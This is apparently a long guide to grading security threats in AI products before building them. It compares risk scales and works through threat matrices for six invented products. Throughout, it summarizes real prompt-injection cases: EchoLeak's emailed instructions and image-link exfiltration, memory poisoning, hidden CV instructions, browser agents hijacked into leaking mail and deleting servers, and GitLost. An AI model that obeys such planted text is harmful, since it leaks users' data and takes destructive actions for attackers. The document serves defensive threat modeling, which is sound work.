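Security specialists disagree about whether an unlikely attack should get a lower grade. OWASP's AI Exchange describes the usual practice, which follows international risk management standards such as ISO 31000. A team estimates likelihood and severity and plots them on a heat map, a colored grid with one on each axis. Managers then focus on the risks where both are high.

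In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't work for systems used at massive scale. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product, so a low likelihood gives "false comfort". Microsoft recommends using impact to set the priority and likelihood to shape the response. A company might rely on manual escalation and human review for rare but severe failures, while frequent failures need automated controls.

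Microsoft's arithmetic depends on how much a product is used. A one-in-a-million event happens thousands of times a day only if there are billions of interactions a day. If the bicycle assistant received 200 messages a day, the same event would happen about once in 14 years. The argument from scale therefore gives a small company little reason to ignore the likelihood of accidents. Rarity in ordinary use doesn't protect against attacks, though, because an attacker who finds the one wording in a million that works can send it again and again.

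The best argument for including likelihood is that money spent on one control can't be spent on another. OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology gives the example of a $100,000 control that would prevent $2,000 of fraud a year and so take 50 years to pay for itself. A team that looked only at the worst imaginable fraud might buy it anyway.

Likelihood is hard to estimate for a product that doesn't exist yet. The AI Exchange lists factors such as the attacker's access, motive and budget, the number of potential attackers, the chance of getting caught, how susceptible the system is, and data on past incidents. The profile shows roughly how many people will have access, and who they are. But the product has no incident history, nobody can test how susceptible it is, and motives are easy to misjudge.

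A poor guess about likelihood can then outweigh a well-founded impact grade. In the Risk Rating Methodology's severity table, high impact with low likelihood is rated medium, and so is low impact with high likelihood. If the bicycle company guessed that nobody would bother to collect phone numbers, the leak of 40,000 records would get the same rating as the theft of the assistant's harmless system prompt.

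The grade in this matrix therefore covers only impact. The team can use likelihood afterwards to order rows with the same grade and to choose between controls. A company whose risk register requires a heat map can add a likelihood column, as *Templates* does. Keeping the two separate makes it easy to update the likelihood after launch, when tests and logs provide some evidence.

Under either approach, the team should finish finding threats before it ranks them. Shostack + Friends' *Focus on high priority threats(?)* warns that people who set priorities too early tend to favor the threats that come to mind first. They may also stop looking once they have found enough threats to use up the budget for fixes, and never return to the ones they ignored. The post adds that a ranking depends on whose harm counts. For example, much academic work on LLM security has focused on model theft, which matters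 most to the companies that make models.

### Schneier's case against worst-case thinking

*Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (Schneier, 2010) criticizes the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. Schneier, a security expert, was writing mainly about terrorism and public policy, but each of his four objections could apply to a threat matrix.

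Schneier first objects that worst-case thinking covers only half of a cost-benefit decision. The impact column does omit what a feature is worth and how likely an attack is. The grade is only one input to the decision, and a team may accept a serious risk for a large enough benefit. But a company that bars every product with a critical row from launching is making the mistake he describes.

His second objection is that worst-case thinking misplaces the burden of proof by making anyone who proposes an action show that the worst case is impossible. The matrix does something similar, since the team can strike out a row only after showing that one of the threat's preconditions is false. This is fair because the proof is usually easy. A developer can confirm from the museum chatbot's specification that it has no tools, whereas nobody can prove that a foreign government has no hidden weapons.

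Schneier also argues that worst cases can support either side of any question. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but without it a country might run short of power. Likewise, without the bicycle assistant, customers might wait on the phone for half an hour, and the matrix has no row for that. The matrix is useful for comparing designs for the assistant, but it can't settle whether the company should build one.

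The last objection is that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, because people fill gaps in their knowledge with imagination. The product's permissions limit this, because the team has to name the data or tool that makes each listed harm possible. If someone worries that an attacker could use the museum's chatbot to bring down the museum's network, the team doesn't grade that threat, because the chatbot can only write plain text to the visitor who asked.

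This reply is more convincing about what the product itself can do than about what happens next. The profile shows that the bicycle assistant can disclose pick-up times and places, but not that a violent former partner might use them. The team has to imagine that, and without a rule it could imagine almost anything. A reasonable rule is to count what someone could do directly with the data or the action, and to leave out harms that would also need a second, unrelated failure. Someone could use a pick-up time and place directly to find a person, so that harm counts.

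### What the published scales measure

Several published scales also run from low to critical. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST maintains. OWASP has two methods, the Risk Rating Methodology and AIVSS. Microsoft has a severity classification for flaws that people report in its AI products.

| Scale | What it rates | What raises the rating | What a team lacks before building |
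|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | One flaw in a system | Easy exploitation; damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability | The flaw |
| OWASP Risk Rating | One risk to one organization | Capable and numerous attackers; a flaw that is easy to find and exploit; technical or business damage | Knowledge of how easy the flaw is to find and exploit |
| AIVSS | One flaw in an AI agent | A high CVSS score; autonomy, powerful tools, memory and other traits of the agent | A CVSS score |
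| Microsoft's classification | One reported flaw in an AI product | Attacks that need no clicks; more confidential data | Knowledge of how the attack works |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, lists the bands for version 4.0 as low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, hardware and software vendors first developed CVSS because people needed a uniform way to rate vulnerabilities. The base score assumes the highest severity for the threat and the environment, and users can adjust it when they know more about either.

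CVSS works well for a flaw in a program that thousands of companies run, but an unbuilt product has no such flaw to score, only permissions that would work as designed. The base score also combines the harm with the difficulty of the attack, so a disaster that is hard to cause can get a moderate score. In one of OWASP's examples for AIVSS, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. This threat would be critical in a threat matrix, but its CVSS base score is 6.9, which is medium, partly because the attacker needs a highly trusted laptop on the local network.

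**AIVSS.** OWASP's system for agents is meant to correct such scores. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, as Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, reports. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits, including autonomy, the power of its tools, memory, and how hard its decisions are to trace. The sum of these scores determines how much to add to the CVSS score:

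uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of traits ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. The water agent's traits add up to 7.5, so the uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 2.3. This brings the score to 9.2, which is critical.

The correction makes sense for the water plant, but it raises almost every score. All ten of OWASP's worked examples come out as high or critical, although their CVSS scores ranged from low to critical. In one, an attacker gradually steers an assistant with no relevant tools into giving inaccurate answers, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, which is high. High scores are expected because the examples assume weak or absent controls. But a team choosing what to fix first needs a scale that more clearly separates wrong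 answers from a city losing its water supply.

AIVSS is still useful before building, because most of the ten traits are design choices. A team can use them as a checklist and ask whether the agent needs long-term memory or the power to act without approval. OWASP advises that when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, restricting the agent will reduce the risk more than patching the flaw.

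**OWASP Risk Rating.** The Risk Rating Methodology comes closest of these scales to suiting an unbuilt product, since OWASP also intends it for concerns that threat modeling raises early on. Its impact anchors can help a team write its own. The top privacy score is for leaks that affect millions of people, so a leak affecting the bicycle company's 40,000 customers would score 7 out of 9. The likelihood half is harder to use early because it includes how easily attackers could discover and exploit a particular flaw. OWASP also notes that people have argued for years about how the method weights attackers' skill, and points readers to more mature alternatives.

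Microsoft rates prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click, the rating drops one level, to "important". That is sensible for deciding which reported flaw to fix first, but it wouldn't lower the grade in a threat matrix, because the stolen data is the same either way and a patient attacker can wait for the click. The prompt injection ratings also ignore how many users are affected, so a flaw that exposes one user's data gets the same rating as one that exposes a million users' data.

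For attacks that work out confidential information from a model's answers, Microsoft's ratings depend on how sensitive the information is. Reconstructing confidential training records is "important", while finding out whether a record was in a confidential training set is "moderate". "Moderate" would be too low for the addiction clinic's model, because having a record there reveals that someone is a patient. Microsoft also uses data classes in its separate scale for online services, with examples from low for public data to critical for highly confidential data. A team can use data classes in its own ratings, because it knows before building what data the product will hold.

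Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, which fits the low grade in the bicycle matrix. It decides whether reports of harmful content are in scope but doesn't rate their severity, so a team can't take a grade from Microsoft for the harmful or false output row.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses CVSS early, but not to determine impact. Its analysis of a healthcare assistant starts from three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and making the service unavailable. Each goal sits at the top of a tree of steps that could lead to it. The impact depends only on the goal. The CVSS measures of exploitability apply to the steps below it and show which path would be easiest for the attacker.

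Nagaraja and Bahsi separate goals from steps, much as the matrix separates threats from routes. They took exploitability scores from known vulnerabilities that resembled each step, and where none existed for an LLM, they had to state their own assumptions. This shows how much a team has to assume before building. A team with little time can grade the goals and leave the exploitability scores until testers have a working product and real flaws to assess.

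## Worked matrices for six kinds of product

The six products in this section and their figures are invented, but the attacks used to test their grades are real. Every matrix assumes the same skilled and patient attacker and uses the small-company thresholds. The tables include the route in the reason and leave out the decision column. Most of the attacks are demonstrations by security companies that sell protection against them, so they are good evidence of what an attacker could take but not of how often such attacks happen.

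### 1. A ferry company's information chatbot

> Anyone can type questions on the company's website, and the chatbot answers in plain text from timetables and travel advice that staff write.
> It has no tools or memory, keeps no messages, and uses a free, downloadable model that the company runs on its own server.

| Threat | Does it apply? | Worst-case impact |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | No: it holds only published information, no supplier handles messages, and the server stores none | Not graded |
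| Tool abuse | No: it has no tools | Not graded |
| Harmful or false output | Yes: a visitor can coax out abuse or an invented offer | Medium: embarrassing screenshots and a few hundred dollars in disputed fares |
| Manipulated decision | No: it approves, ranks and scores nothing | Not graded |
| Poisoned stored data | No: only staff edit the pages it reads | Not graded |
| Resource exhaustion | Yes: anyone can send messages | Medium: the chat is down for days, though the timetable page still works |
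| Theft of the model or prompt | Yes: visitors can coax out the instructions | Low: they get a tone of voice and a model that is free anyway |

Four rows don't apply, and the rest are rated medium or lower. The ferry chatbot has no private data to leak, but it can still appear to leak some. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a catalogue of attacks on companies' AI systems, describes a test by the security company Resecurity. The testers persuaded an assistant to act as a Linux support tool, then asked it for a system file that lists user accounts. The model had no access to the file, so it made up a realistic one. Someone could get the ferry chatbot to invent a passenger list in the same way and post a screenshot. The company might need days to convince people that there had been no breach, so false output is rated medium rather than low.

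The most important design fact is who runs the model. If the ferry company rented its model, passengers' messages would go to a supplier, and a few passengers would mention a heart condition when asking whether they can bring oxygen aboard. Data exfiltration would then apply, with a high grade, because health details are sensitive. The museum from earlier examples does rent its model, so its chatbot is graded one level higher than the ferry company's, even though a visitor couldn't tell the two apart.

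According to Intrinsec, the security company Pillar set up a decoy AI server and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about 40 days. The attackers scanned the internet for unprotected model servers and resold access to them. The ferry company's server faces the same threat, which the matrix lists under resource exhaustion. The company can largely avoid it by making the server accept requests only from the company's website.

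The matrix would have missed a case that the security company Sysdig reported in June 2026. Attackers took over someone's model server and had the model study scans of other organizations' networks and suggest how to break in. The server's owner lost some capacity, but none of the seven rows covers an attacker who uses the model against others. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* lists malicious use of a chatbot's capabilities among the risks of simple chatbots. A team worried about this should add an eighth row.

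### 2. An engineering firm's document search

> When one of the 300 employees asks a question, the software searches the staff handbook, project minutes and that employee's own mailbox for passages to give the model. Answers appear with images and links. A supplier hosts the model, which has no tools or memory.

| Threat | Does it apply? | Worst-case impact |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Yes: a stranger's email can carry instructions, and an image can carry data out; the supplier also handles every passage | Critical: administrators' passwords in old emails |
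| Tool abuse | No: the software does the searching, and the model can't call anything | Not graded |
| Harmful or false output | Yes: a planted email can supply a false answer | High: a false account number diverts up to $80,000, the bank's monthly cap on payments to new accounts |
| Manipulated decision | No: it ranks passages only to choose what to read, and employees make the decisions | Not graded |
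| Poisoned stored data | Yes: anyone can email the staff | Medium: days spent finding and deleting planted messages |
| Resource exhaustion | Yes: an attacker with an employee account can ask endless questions | Medium: the supplier stops the service at $3,000 a month |
| Theft of the model or prompt | Yes: any employee can coax out the prompt | Low: it contains only formatting rules |

The grade for data exfiltration depends on whether the search includes mailboxes. Without them, strangers would have no easy way to get text into the model's input, and the most private material it could leak would be project minutes, so the grade would be medium. False output would then have the highest grade, because an attacker with an employee account could still put a false account number in the minutes. Two firms using the same search software could therefore need very different controls if they switch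 on different sources.

The EchoLeak attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which closely resembles this product. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files, internal websites and chats. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that an outsider only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, instructions in it got the model to write an image link that leaked the most sensitive information available to it. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on common topics, such as leave and new employees.

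The attack could have taken anything in the model's input, including earlier messages in the chat and files that Copilot had just retrieved. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Ravia's team at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 (critical) on the CVSS scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high).

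A threat matrix would have flagged EchoLeak from the product's profile alone. Strangers could get text into the model's input, the model could read private files, and answers could load images. When the attack became public, Willison (2025) wrote that researchers had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products.

It is less certain that a team would have graded it correctly, because Copilot had three safeguards. One was a classifier that looked for injected instructions, and a classifier wouldn't lower a grade. The other two were a filter that removed outside links from answers and a browser setting that allowed images only from approved addresses. Both are ordinary software that the model can't change, so a team might reasonably have counted them as firm limits. But the filter missed a less common way of writing links, and one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch any address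 it received. Before relying on an approved list, a team has to find out what each service on it does with a request, and the design documents may not include that.

Google's equivalent, Gemini Enterprise, had a similar flaw called GeminiJack. According to Intrinsec, the assistant picked up instructions from a shared document, calendar invitation or email during an ordinary search, and an image again carried the data out. Another attack, Copirate 365, planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, which it kept following in later conversations. If the engineering firm gave its assistant long-term memory, staff might have to check what it had stored about each of 300 people. That could take weeks and would raise the rating for poisoned stored data to high.

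Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) covers a later flaw, which Microsoft fixed before any known exploitation. Microsoft rated it critical, though its CVSS score was only 6.5, partly because the attack needed some user action. In the matrix, the threat is also critical for any product that can reach the same kind of data, because the need for user action doesn't lower a grade.

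### 3. A hotel group's CV screener

> Applicants upload CVs, and the model scores each one from 0 to 100 against the job description. Recruiters see only the 20 highest-scoring applicants for each vacancy.
> The group runs an unmodified public model on its own servers. Each run reads one CV, and the software discards any output that isn't a number.

| Threat | Does it apply? | Worst-case impact |
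|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | No: each run sees one CV, only recruiters can see the score, and no supplier is involved | Not graded |
| Tool abuse | No: it has no tools | Not graded |
| Harmful or false output | No: recruiters see only a number, and the next row covers a false one | Not graded |
| Manipulated decision | Yes: applicants write the text that the model judges | High: up to 3,000 people a year lose their place on a shortlist, and the group can only partly put that right |
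| Poisoned stored data | No: staff write the job descriptions, and no score affects a later run | Not graded |
| Resource exhaustion | Yes: anyone can upload files | Medium: recruitment stops for days |
| Theft of the model or prompt | Yes: repeated applications reveal what scores well | Low: mostly the requirements in the job advertisement |

As many rows are irrelevant to the CV screener as to the ferry company's chatbot. But an applicant can hide instructions in a CV for the model to give it full marks, and someone better qualified then drops off the list without finding out why. A team could easily overlook this threat and assume the screener is safer than the chatbot, because it has no tools, sends nothing out and never talks to anyone.

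One applicant who cheats displaces one person, but the grade has to cover a whole campaign. The group fills 150 vacancies a year. An attacker who sent in 20 planted CVs for each, under invented names, could displace all 3,000 people who would otherwise have been on the lists. The group could invite some of them to apply again, but by then many of the jobs would be filled and some of the applicants would have found other work. The harm is therefore high both in the number of people affected and in the time needed to reverse it.

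The grade depends on whether a low score hides an application from recruiters. If recruiters read every CV and used the score only to decide the order, a planted CV would waste some of their time, and the highest grade would be medium. Reading 8,000 CVs a year at two minutes each would take about 270 hours. A hotel group could manage that, but the lower grade is valid only if recruiters do read every CV.

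Companies try to influence AI recommendations in a similar way. Intrinsec reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, behind website buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The matrix would have included this threat for an assistant with memory, under "manipulated decision" and "poisoned stored data".

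The count covers attempts, whether or not they worked. Still, they came from ordinary businesses that stood to gain from a favorable judgment, as every job applicant does. If the hotel group later trained the screener on the people it had hired, applicants who had cheated successfully would become examples of good applicants, and the threat of poisoned stored data would also apply.

### 4. An online shop's refund agent

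> Signed-in customers type complaints to an agent. The agent reads the customer's own orders, without names or addresses, and can issue refunds within the payment system's limits. A supplier hosts the model, and the agent has no memory.

This is the shop whose refund limits and five-day checks would let an attacker take $300,000.

| Threat | Does it apply? | Worst-case impact |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Yes: customers can reach only their own orders, but the supplier handles every complaint | High: some complaints mention illness or debt |
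| Tool abuse | Yes: customers type to a model that can pay out money | Critical: $300,000 |
| Harmful or false output | Yes: a customer can coax out abuse or a false promise | Medium: screenshots and a few disputed promises |
| Manipulated decision | Yes: the agent judges whether a refund is due | Same $300,000, graded under tool abuse |
| Poisoned stored data | No: customers can't change order records, and there is no memory | Not graded |
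| Resource exhaustion | Yes: every message costs money | Medium: the $2,000 monthly budget runs out, and staff answer complaints by hand |
| Theft of the model or prompt | Yes: customers can coax out the prompt | Medium: it contains the shop's internal refund rules |

An attacker could get the money by persuading the agent that a refund is due or by getting it to issue one without any judgment. The shop could therefore grade the loss in either row, as long as it does so only once.

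The critical grade depends on whether the payment system waits for the warehouse to scan returned goods. If it does, and staff deal with parcels that never arrived, an attacker who controls the agent gains almost nothing. Data exfiltration would then have the highest grade, and a refund limit wouldn't lower that grade because it depends on what customers write and who handles it.

In *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the security company Zenity describes a demonstration in which it took control of Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in AI agent. The agent filled the victim's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It couldn't check out, so it asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus charged the victim's card.

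A matrix for Rufus would have flagged tool abuse, because an assistant that can place orders has a tool that spends money. The route to that abuse would have been easier to miss. In the refund agent's profile, "signed-in customers" also covers a hijacked browser agent signed in as the customer, although the phrase suggests a person typing. The hijacked agent can reach that customer's orders and request refunds on them. This doesn't change the shop's grades, but checking which customer is signed in won't prove that the customer is making the request.

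### 5. A travel agency's assistant with email and a browser

> The assistant reads and sends mail for eight employees and sorts their incoming mail by urgency. It also works in each employee's own browser, which stays signed in to booking sites, the bank and shared files. It saves notes, reads the browser history, and uses a model that a supplier hosts.

| Threat | Does it apply? | Worst-case impact |
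|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Yes: emails and web pages can carry instructions, and any page request can carry data out | Critical: password-reset emails open the agency's other accounts |
| Tool abuse | Yes: the same text can direct the browser and the outgoing mail | Critical: bookings and shared files deleted for good |
| Harmful or false output | Yes: employees rely on its summaries | High: a summary leaves out a flight change, and 200 customers miss their trip |
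| Manipulated decision | Yes: it ranks mail by urgency | Medium: urgent messages wait for days |
| Poisoned stored data | Yes: outsiders' text can end up in notes or browser history | Medium: days spent clearing planted entries |
| Resource exhaustion | Yes: long emails and pages use up a paid allowance | Medium: $1,500 and a week of sorting mail by hand |
| Theft of the model or prompt | Yes: an email can ask for the prompt | Low: it contains only the agency's writing style |

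Every row applies, and the agency would need at least two changes to bring the highest grade below critical. If the agency gave the assistant a separate browser that wasn't signed in to anything, an attacker could still have the assistant request a password reset on a booking site and open the link that arrived by email. If the assistant had no browser, it could still forward the reset email to the attacker. If it lost access to the mailbox but kept the signed-in browser, it could open the same mail on the web.

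OpenAI demonstrated a milder version of the problem in an internal test of its own browser agent, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. An automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI acknowledges in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that an agent becomes a more valuable target as it helps with more of the user's work.

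Zenity got much further in demonstrations on five browser agents. In one, a single email made Claude in Chrome leak the victim's Gmail and share their entire Google Drive after a routine request to summarize the inbox. The attack also used password resets to take over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts. In another, a calendar invitation led Perplexity's Comet browser to local files and the victim's password manager. Perplexity blocked access to local files, but Zenity then got around the block twice.

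Attackers could also cause permanent damage. Zenity planted false entries in the browser history and got Gemini in Chrome to delete live servers from a victim's Amazon cloud account. Together, these results support critical grades for both data exfiltration and tool abuse. The travel agency's profile would have flagged every route used in these attacks, except possibly the browsing history. Few people would think of their own history as text from a stranger, though any website can add to it.

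An agency can't rely on its own security software to notice data leaving if the assistant runs on the supplier's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. An email contained a hidden instruction for the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address that included that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in any of the victim's logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against the public.

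AI browsers that look alike can differ greatly in security. The same-origin policy normally prevents one website from reading another. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether a malicious page could use the AI agents in seven browsers to get around this policy (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*). They stole data this way in Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also gave their agents the access that the attack requires, so only the model's resistance to injection could prevent it. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access and had stronger security.

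The matrix would separate the seven products if the profile recorded what the agent can read on other sites and whether it can fill in forms. A buyer comparing feature lists might see little difference between them, because all seven summarize web pages. Even the more restrictive designs need a full check. Edge was in the safer group in this test, but Zenity got Edge's agent to leak a user's browsing history and corrupt a database on the user's computer.

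Asking the user for approval makes less difference than it seems to. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome. Any other extension in the same browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high under the default setting and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data silently. Both settings would rate critical in the matrix, because the same mailbox is at stake and Zenity reports that its email attack worked even when Claude was set to ask first.

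### 6. A small studio's coding agent

> Six developers make a gardening app with 6,000 users. Their agent reads the code, public bug reports and web pages, and runs commands on a developer's laptop with that developer's permissions. A developer approves every change before release. A supplier hosts the model.

| Threat | Does it apply? | Worst-case impact |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Yes: anyone can file a bug report, and a command can send files anywhere | Critical: the laptop holds keys to the studio's servers and app store account |
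| Tool abuse | Yes: the same report can lead to a harmful command | Critical: users' records and all backups deleted for good |
| Harmful or false output | Yes: the agent proposes code that a developer may accept | High: a hidden flaw reaches 6,000 phones |
| Manipulated decision | No: developers approve the changes, and the agent scores nothing | Not graded |
| Poisoned stored data | Yes: the agent relies on notes and settings saved with the code | High: weeks spent checking for planted changes |
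| Resource exhaustion | Yes: planted text can keep the agent working | Medium: the account stops at $2,000 |
| Theft of the model or prompt | Yes: a bug report can ask for the prompt | Low: anyone can find the prompt of a popular coding agent online |

The highest grade depends on where the agent runs. The studio could put it in a temporary environment with a copy of the code, no keys and no network access beyond the model supplier. An attacker who controlled the agent could then steal the source code or ruin the copy, which is medium for this studio. The highest grade would drop only from critical to high, because a developer might still approve bad code. For a studio whose source code was its main asset, theft of the code alone might cost more than $100,000 and keep data exfiltration critical.

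The GitLost attack on GitHub's automated agents is a good test of the first row. *GitLost* (Levi) describes how someone with no account at the target organization could obtain data from its private projects by posting a bug report in a public one. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents could read across the whole organization and posted the private data as public comments. Nobody has confirmed a real attack.

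The matrix would have flagged GitLost, since a profile would show that anyone can write the reports, that the agent reads private projects and that its replies are public. The organization-wide access was decisive, because an agent with access only to the public project would have had nothing private to post.

Attackers can plant instructions in error reports as well as bug reports. Intrinsec describes tests by the company Tenet Security that used error reports, which apps send automatically to a monitoring service. Tenet found 2,388 organizations where an outsider could submit a false one. When developers asked their coding agents to fix the errors, more than 100 agents acted on instructions in Tenet's reports. If the profile listed "error logs" as internal data, the studio would miss this route, so it should record who can cause an entry to appear in the logs.

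Suppliers can inject instructions too. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted that its official command-line tool had returned error messages written for AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). In these messages, the company asked for the computer's login name and network address, the agent's instructions and other details. It described this as a measure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. Nothing indicates that any agent sent the information. The studio should treat the output of every command as text from whoever runs the service behind it, even if the studio pays that company.

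Some attacks in 2026 didn't involve the model. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes eight flaws that Manifold Security found in seven coding agents. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, lets a project's settings name a command for it to run. The agents ran Git at startup, so opening a stranger's project could run the stranger's command on the developer's computer. Heaton quotes OpenAI's advisory for its agent Codex, which confirms that the command ran without the user's approval and outside the sandbox, the restricted environment for the agent's commands.

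The matrix would have graded tool abuse as critical for an agent with a developer's full rights. Lowering that grade because of the sandbox would have been wrong, since the sandbox covered only some of the commands that ran. The studio's temporary environment has to contain everything the agent does, including at startup.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports a similar gap in four coding agents. They were supposed to install the exact version of a plugin that someone had reviewed, but they never verified that the code they received was that version. As with EchoLeak's approved list, ordinary software was meant to enforce the limit and didn't. A team grading a plan can't test such limits, so it should record which ones a lower grade depends on and test those first once the product exists.

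Attackers have already used agent add-ons to steal from people. In February 2026, the security company Bitdefender found that about 17% of the add-ons it analyzed for the agent OpenClaw were malicious, according to Intrinsec. Some searched the user's files for private keys and sent them out. If the studio allows add-ons, the profile has to list their authors among the people who can direct the agent, and the keys on the laptop again make the grade critical.

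### The six products side by side

A dash means that the threat does not apply. The bottom row gives the design fact that most affects each product's highest grade.

| | 1. Ferry chatbot | 2. Document search | 3. CV screener | 4. Refund agent | 5. Email and browser assistant | 6. Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | – | Critical | – | High | Critical | Critical |
| Tool abuse | – | – | – | Critical | Critical | Critical |
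| Harmful or false output | Medium | High | – | Medium | High | High |
| Manipulated decision | – | – | High | Graded under tool abuse | Medium | – |
| Poisoned stored data | – | Medium | – | – | Medium | High |
| Resource exhaustion | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Theft of the model or prompt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Deciding design fact | Who runs the model | Whether the search includes mailboxes | Whether a low score hides an application | Whether refunds wait for returned goods | None alone: both the mailbox and the signed-in browser | Whether the agent runs where the keys are |

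## How reliable the judgements are and what they miss

Every grade in the six matrices is a judgment, and another team might have graded the same products differently. Researchers have measured this kind of disagreement, though mostly for flaws in ordinary software. There is less evidence on how many threats teams overlook. A matrix built around an attacker also leaves out some harms.

### The same threats on two scales

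For each of their 52 threats, Moia and colleagues imagined one attack and scored it with both CVSS 3.1, which rates the severity of a flaw, and the OWASP Risk Rating, which combines likelihood with impact. Because the same people judged the same attacks, differences between the two sets of scores should come mainly from the scales.

The labels matched for 29 threats. OWASP's label was higher for 17 and CVSS's was higher for six. Six threats were critical on OWASP's scale and none were on CVSS, where the top score was 8.5. The table shows some of the sharper contrasts.

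| Threat | CVSS 3.1 | OWASP likelihood | OWASP impact | Likelihood × impact | OWASP label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of user data | 3.1, low | 6.5 | 3.8 | 24.4 | High |
| Leak of the system prompt | 3.1, low | 6.3 | 3.8 | 23.4 | High |
| Running up the victim's bill | 6.9, medium | 6.8 | 6.0 | 40.5 | Critical |
| Planted text that blocks a feature | 5.9, medium | 5.8 | 5.8 | 33.1 | Medium |
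| Jailbreak written with another model's help | 7.6, high | 5.9 | 3.3 | 19.1 | Medium |
| Text that imitates the chat's hidden formatting | 6.4, medium | 6.1 | 3.3 | 19.9 | High |

Theft of user data rates low on CVSS and high on OWASP's scale, partly because the scales count different things. CVSS lowers the score if the victim has to do something first, and OWASP's scale doesn't. OWASP's scale also counts how hard it is to trace the attacker. Here, loss of confidentiality scored 6 out of 9 and loss of traceability scored 9, so the attacker's anonymity contributed more to the impact score than the stolen data did. If the attack had been fully traceable, the OWASP rating would have been medium.

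Both scales also give theft of user data the same impact as a leaked system prompt, while the bicycle company's matrix grades data theft as critical and prompt theft as low. Running up the bill is critical in Moia and colleagues' table but medium in all the worked matrices that have a spending cap. Moia and colleagues had no particular product in mind, and they describe their scores as references, not exact measurements. A team that has its own product profile shouldn't copy a grade from a general list.

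### How a lookup table reverses an order

The blocked feature has a product of 33.1 and a medium label, while theft of user data has a product of 24.4 and a high label. Moia and colleagues calculated the products themselves to see how the values were spread. OWASP's method doesn't multiply the two averages. It sorts each into one of three bands and then looks up the label in a grid:

| | Likelihood below 3 | Likelihood from 3 to below 6 | Likelihood 6 or more |
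|---|---|---|---|
| Impact 6 or more | Medium | High | Critical |
| Impact from 3 to below 6 | Low | Medium | High |
| Impact below 3 | Note | Low | Medium |

The blocked feature scores just below 6 on both likelihood and impact, which puts it in the middle cell. Theft of user data scores above 6 on likelihood, and its much lower impact score still counts as medium, so it is one cell to the right. A threat's cell doesn't depend on how close its scores are to a border. Likelihood times impact can be anything from 9 to almost 36 in the middle cell, and from 18 to almost 54 in the cell to its right. Because these ranges overlap, 16 of the 19 threats labelled high have a lower likelihood times impact than the blocked feature.

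The borders between bands also make the labels sensitive to small differences. The last two threats in the first table have the same impact. Likelihood is the average of eight factors, which add up to 47 points for the jailbreak and 49 for the imitation formatting. The high band starts at a total of 48, so one more point would have raised the jailbreak from medium to high.

Someone could defend the first reversal by arguing that likelihood deserves more weight than it gets when it is simply multiplied by impact. A label that depends on one point out of 72 is harder to defend, especially when the points are estimates.

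### Which pairs of risks a matrix can rank

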